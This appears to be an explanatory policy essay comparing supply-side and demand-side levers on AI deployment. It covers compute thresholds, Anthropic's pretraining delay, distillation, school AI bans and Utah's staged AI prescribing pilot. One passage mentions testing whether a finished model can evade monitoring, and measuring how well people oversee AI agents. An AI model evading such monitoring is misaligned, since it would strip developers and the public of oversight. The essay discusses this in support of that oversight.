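The argument shows that average adoption is a poor guide to rare disasters, but not that the risk is high. The numbers in the example are invented, and the result depends heavily on how many people would try and whether AI helps with the hardest stages. Better defences could also lower the chances of success at several stages at once. Crime figures can't supply the real values. Controlled tests of how far novices get with and without a model would be better evidence of capability, and investigations of failed plots would help show how many people try and what stopped them.

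## What governments and developers can change on each side

The threshold model gives a rough idea of where a rule would change deployment most. In the earlier example, half of firms adopted a system with a capability of 0.9, a price of 5 and an integration cost of 40. A rule capping every available system at a capability of 0.5 would have cut adoption to 10%. But a cap of 0.9, when a perfect system would otherwise have been available, would have cut adoption only from 55% to 50%. Controls on supply do little once the systems on sale are good enough for most of the people who want them.

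Rules on buyers change the other terms in the calculation. If the law required a person to check the system's output, at a cost of 10 to each firm, adoption would fall from 50% to 39%. If the government instead paid adopters 10, adoption would rise to 61%.

| Side | Tool | How it changes deployment | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Research funding | Makes new capabilities possible or cheaper | The results also help people the funder wanted to hold back |
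| Supply | Chip controls | Make large models harder to train and run | Smuggling, chips rented abroad, more efficient training |
| Supply | Testing before release | Holds a model back until its developer fixes what testers find | Users discover abilities that the testers missed |
| Supply | Delayed or restricted release | Gives defenders and researchers time | Another developer releases something similar |
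| Demand | Procurement | Large buyers refuse a product or insist on changes | Staff use their own accounts |
| Demand | Liability | Adds the expected cost of harm to the cost of adoption | Contracts pass the cost on, or the firm can't pay |
| Demand | Professional licensing | Reserves a task for qualified people | Customers ask a general chatbot instead |
| Demand | Reimbursement | Pays adopters when the benefit goes to someone else | Providers use the tool for the payment, whether or not it helps |
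| Demand | Bans on particular uses | Close the lawful market | Use continues out of sight |
| Demand | Purchase commitments | Promise a market before the product exists | Products meet the specification but not the need |

Training more engineers, as Ding recommends, would also lower integration costs for every adopter.

### Wind turbines and vaccines

In the 1980s, California and the US government made wind farms profitable to build. In *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, Nemet (2009) found that the new market did not also prompt important inventions. Filings of highly cited patents, a common sign of an important invention, fell steeply just as wind power became a multi-billion-dollar market.

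Nemet gives three explanations. The industry quickly settled on one design, which left little room for alternatives. Inventors didn't know how long the support would last, so an idea that needed several years to pay off was a poor investment. Government research funding was also falling, and presidents were taking less interest in energy.

The policy still led companies to build wind farms, and operators learned to run them better. The cost of Californian wind power eventually fell by a factor of ten without any radical change to the three-bladed turbine. Research funding fell in the same years, so the case shows that a guaranteed market did not make up for lost research money. It doesn't show that demand can never lead to a major invention. ITIF (2011), an American technology think tank, argues roughly that policies that work through prices can't do this, but the study of drug markets described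 earlier found that more new drugs appeared where the market was growing.

If AI is similar, a government that subsidised AI tutoring would mostly get cheaper and more polished versions of today's chatbots. To get a different kind of system, it would probably have to fund research as well. The mix of subsidies and research funding may also affect who gains, since Hötte found that push and pull were associated with different changes in the use of labour.

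Purchase commitments are meant to remove uncertainty about support by making the promise binding. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to buy vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, explain why an ordinary market would have supplied too little. A company has to build a factory before it negotiates a price, and buyers can then push the price down towards the cost of production. A company that expects this builds a small factory or none.

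The commitment capped the price at $3.50 a dose for ten years and paid a subsidy on top. Each company's share of the subsidy was proportional to the yearly supply it promised. The donors expected a need for 200 million doses a year, so when GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million a year, each secured 15% of the fund, or $225 million. A flat subsidy per dose would have worked less well, because a single supplier with a small factory could have gradually collected the whole fund.

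By 2018 the pneumococcal vaccine reached nearly half of the children in the 73 eligible countries. To estimate how much of this was due to the commitment, Kremer and colleagues compared it with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international body bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in the eligible countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine.

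That is a large effect, but it comes from comparing two vaccines, and the three economists had helped design the scheme. They acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it. Pneumococcal vaccines were already in late-stage trials when the scheme began, so it tested whether a promised market can get a nearly finished product made and delivered in quantity, not whether it can bring about a distant invention. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) conclude in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* that the best design depends heavily on how far along the product is.

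A similar commitment could help with the backlog of software flaws. A fund could pay for each repair that a program's maintainers accept, which would give developers a reason to build the missing tool. Paying for each reported flaw instead would make the backlog worse.

### Acting before the effects are known

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a difficulty for any regulator that is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people and firms have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

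The dilemma is worse under technology push than under demand pull. If people use AI for things they already wanted done, a regulator can study those things in advance. Banks and police knew a lot about investment fraud before chatbots arrived. But a regulator in 2021 would have had little reason to write rules for AI companions.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. For AI, this favours releasing a model to a few users first, or approving a use for a trial period. A company can quickly withdraw a model it offers online, at least until customers have rebuilt their work around it, but it can't take back a model's weights (the numbers that define it) once it has published them.

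### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the clearest supply-side decision of late 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced the delay on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

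The delay looks much smaller when measured by when dangerous capabilities arrive. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, to estimate that the delay would postpone these capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. It is so low mainly because research continues in the meantime. A team that starts training in January instead of November can use two more months of ideas, so it starts later but trains a better model.

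Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
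| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's medians, and they assume that the wait stays in force for as long as AI is speeding up its own development. The wait causes more delay than a single postponement would because it recurs with every model and slows the loop in which each model helps build the next. But the estimates have wide ranges, and they come from forecasters who expect that loop to be fast. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that outside obstacles determine the pace of change, a few weeks' delay in AI research would hardly affect white-collar work.

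The two-to-three-day estimate also doesn't measure security, which is what Anthropic wanted from the delay. If the six weeks made the weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postponed nothing. To judge that, an outsider would have to know how secure the weights were in November and in January, and Anthropic has good reasons not to publish that information.

It is also unclear what Anthropic would have done otherwise. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the decision changed much less than the announcement suggested. Another commenter replied that faking such a public statement would be risky, because an employee might expose it.

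### Thresholds that efficient training can slip under

Laws that apply to the most capable models have usually identified them by the computing power used in training, because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The European Union set its threshold for extra duties at 10^25.

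Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. This makes a threshold of 10^26 much weaker, since models near the frontier can fall below it. A developer that has trained one larger model still counts as a frontier developer in California, but its smaller models can fall outside the duties that apply to each new model.

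Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. If developers need a third as much computing power each year to reach the same capability, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, just above the European threshold, and well below it in three. A regulator who keeps lowering the threshold to catch such models will also catch a growing number of universities and small companies.

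backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, saw a bigger problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips. If a dangerous model needs fewer chips, inspectors have to find much smaller sites. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" of its models, so its strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26. That would leave compute monitoring useful at the very top, where it matters most at any given moment, though not for long after each advance.

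OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means a better model. As *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal, developers would agree on limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

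Loss captures improvements in algorithms that a count of operations misses, but it leaves out the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone would therefore give developers a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns could bring its own alignment risks. Anthropic prefers both to test the finished model, including whether it can evade monitoring, and to measure how much AI contributes to building new AI.

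Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting what developers use their chips for. In their example, a company that uses 66% of its computing power to make models more capable would cut that to 20% and use 51% to serve customers. They admit that a company under pressure could cheat their basic auditing method, but think extra checks could keep the error to about 6%.

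The proposal to slow frontier development could also speed up the use of existing models, because leaving more chips for customers would lower prices and loosen usage limits. That might be a good tradeoff for someone who worries mainly about future systems, but not for someone who worries about fraud committed with existing models.

All of these schemes depend on outsiders being able to check what happens inside a developer. The evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. This is a fair concern, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement.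 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing three measures instead: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Evaluators from several organisations would check them.

### Copied and downloadable models

Even a well-enforced rule on a few companies may not hold a capability back for long. Other developers can get around it through distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. They need to ask the stronger model many questions, but they don't have to smuggle chips or steal files. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In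 Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), a US official said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the Chinese have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Restricted release gives some protection because it stops outsiders from distilling the model, but it does nothing about weights that a developer publishes deliberately. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo, which anyone can download, passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5. Limiting who may use Opus 5.5 doesn't stop anyone from doing the tasks that Ergo can do.

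Controls on supply therefore mostly delay the spread of a capability. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a restricted model can find serious software flaws and rivals catch up in eight months, defenders have eight months to make repairs. The hospital in the earlier example takes 100 days to install a fix, so it could finish in time if the software's makers write the fixes in the first four months. Project Glasswing gave selected defenders this kind of head start, but recorded repairs have lagged far behind.

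### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. New York's one-year pause covers every student through eighth grade, about 600,000 children, or two thirds of the district's students (Gould 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). It makes exceptions for children with disabilities and those learning English. Los Angeles installed software that blocks generative AI on students' laptops and tablets (Dale 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). The district had launched its own AI platform in 2024, but it later failed (Blume 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*).

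Both districts had restricted ChatGPT before they imposed their AI moratoriums. Los Angeles banned it in December 2022, and New York blocked it in January 2023. According to *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT by May, and Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy by August.

The new rules reach further because they cover AI built into other products. New York is switching off AI features in 38 programs that its schools already use, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). Taitt reports in *No AI until high school* that the city had told principals in July to pause software purchases. A district is a large customer, so software companies have a reason to offer versions without AI.

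These measures should work best on AI that students never asked for. If a reading program adds a chatbot and the district turns it off, few ten-year-olds will look for a replacement, but a 13-year-old who wants help with an essay can use a phone at home. Ross (2026) makes the same point about personal devices and accounts in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future*. Rules on buyers generally have more leverage under demand pull, but an institution's refusal to buy can also be a strong check on technology push. That refusal is weakest when users want the product and can get it elsewhere.

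Nobody has measured the effect of either ban. It will be hard to do in New York because, Chalkbeat reports, officials had little hard data on how much AI schools were using, which leaves no good baseline. New York's ban ends after eighth grade, so comparing eighth- and ninth-graders could partly make up for this. If 35% of eighth-graders and 55% of ninth-graders use AI for schoolwork every week next spring, some of that 20-point gap would exist without the ban, because older students have more essays to write. If the gap had been five points in spring 2026, the ban's estimated effect would be 15 points, but the city would have needed to survey students then. Because high schools also have limits, the comparison would measure only the effect of the stricter rule for younger students.

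A drop in use would also not show that children learned more. To find out whether they did, the districts would need to compare test results or written work done without AI.

### Utah's staged prescribing

Utah is letting an AI system work with less supervision as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

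This is a practical answer to the Collingridge dilemma, because Utah can learn about the effects while the pilot is still easy to stop. But the number of patients limits how much it can learn. If the doctor finds no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without one, the limit falls to about 0.6%. That may be low enough for an acne cream but not for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose, so a pilot for riskier medicines would need many more patients in its first stage.

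The stages also test demand. If few people use the service while a doctor must approve each prescription, and many use it once that requirement ends, the doctor's approval was probably making the service slow or expensive. If use stays low throughout, patients may not want an AI to prescribe for them.

Other rules on professional work are simpler to write but easier to get around. An Illinois law of August 2025 prohibits anyone from offering therapy by AI, while letting licensed therapists use AI for paperwork. People can still describe their problems to a general chatbot. Liability law lets firms choose their own safeguards. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about a discount fare, which gives other companies a reason to check what their chatbots tell customers. The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, so the incentive depends on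 many customers complaining.

Reimbursement can encourage a use that mostly helps someone other than the adopter, such as the AI described earlier that marks suspicious areas on scans. If the tool costs a hospital $9 per scan in fees and staff time, and an insurer pays the hospital $12 per scan for using it, the hospital gains $3 each time, even if the tool finds no extra tumours. The insurer should therefore pay only where trials have shown a benefit.

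### A few developers or millions of users

The main argument for controlling supply is that a handful of companies build the most capable models, while millions of people use them. A single test before release covers every later use, including uses nobody has thought of. Controlling supply may also be the only protection against very rare attacks, since police can't watch everyone who might attempt one.

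Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging precedent. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only ten have built or acquired them, although dozens could have. Vermeer (2024) compares their history with those of the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, and concludes that physical things, such as nuclear material, are much easier to control than things that aren't physical. In the 1990s, for example, the United States restricted the export of encryption, but the code spread online and even in a printed book, and the government relaxed most of the rules in 2000.

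AI shares features with both nuclear technology and genetic engineering. Chips are physical and expensive, while weights and algorithms are easy to copy. Vermeer suggests governance like that of nuclear technology for AI that is dangerous, needs large resources and relies on equipment that inspectors can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but widely accessible, genetic engineering may be a better guide, because its governance relied more on researchers' norms. As training becomes more efficient, a given capability moves from the first group to the second.

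Rules on use can target specific harms. The same model can write a clinic's newsletter and recommend a drug dose, and a licensing rule can restrict the dosing advice without affecting the newsletter. Such rules also still apply if a model leaks, because a hospital must meet the same standard whether its model came from Anthropic, a Chinese company or a free download. And since a regulator can write them for one sector at a time, a mistake does less damage than a mistaken limit on all AI development.

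The main weakness of rules on use is that they bind only people who obey the law or whom the authorities can catch. They also miss much of what happens inside AI companies, where a model can speed up research long before there is a customer to regulate. Amodei has proposed a waiting period to fill that gap. It resembles a rule on use, because the model already exists and is allowed to do other work, but it applies to the few companies at the top of the supply chain.

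The choice between controlling supply and regulating use depends on the harm. Supply controls make most sense where a single successful misuse would be disastrous, few developers have the capability and defenders can use the delay. For bad medical advice, unfair hiring or careless use in schools, rules on use are more precise and will still work after any one developer loses its lead.

Many of the institutions that would apply rules on use already exist, and in the United States they are mostly local. For example, states license doctors and school districts buy software. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Washington is debating whether federal law should override state rules on AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles almost entirely for developers, but he wants any federal law to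 be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. A federal law that overrode the states and regulated only developers would give up many demand-side tools, including the power Utah used to set the terms of its pilot.
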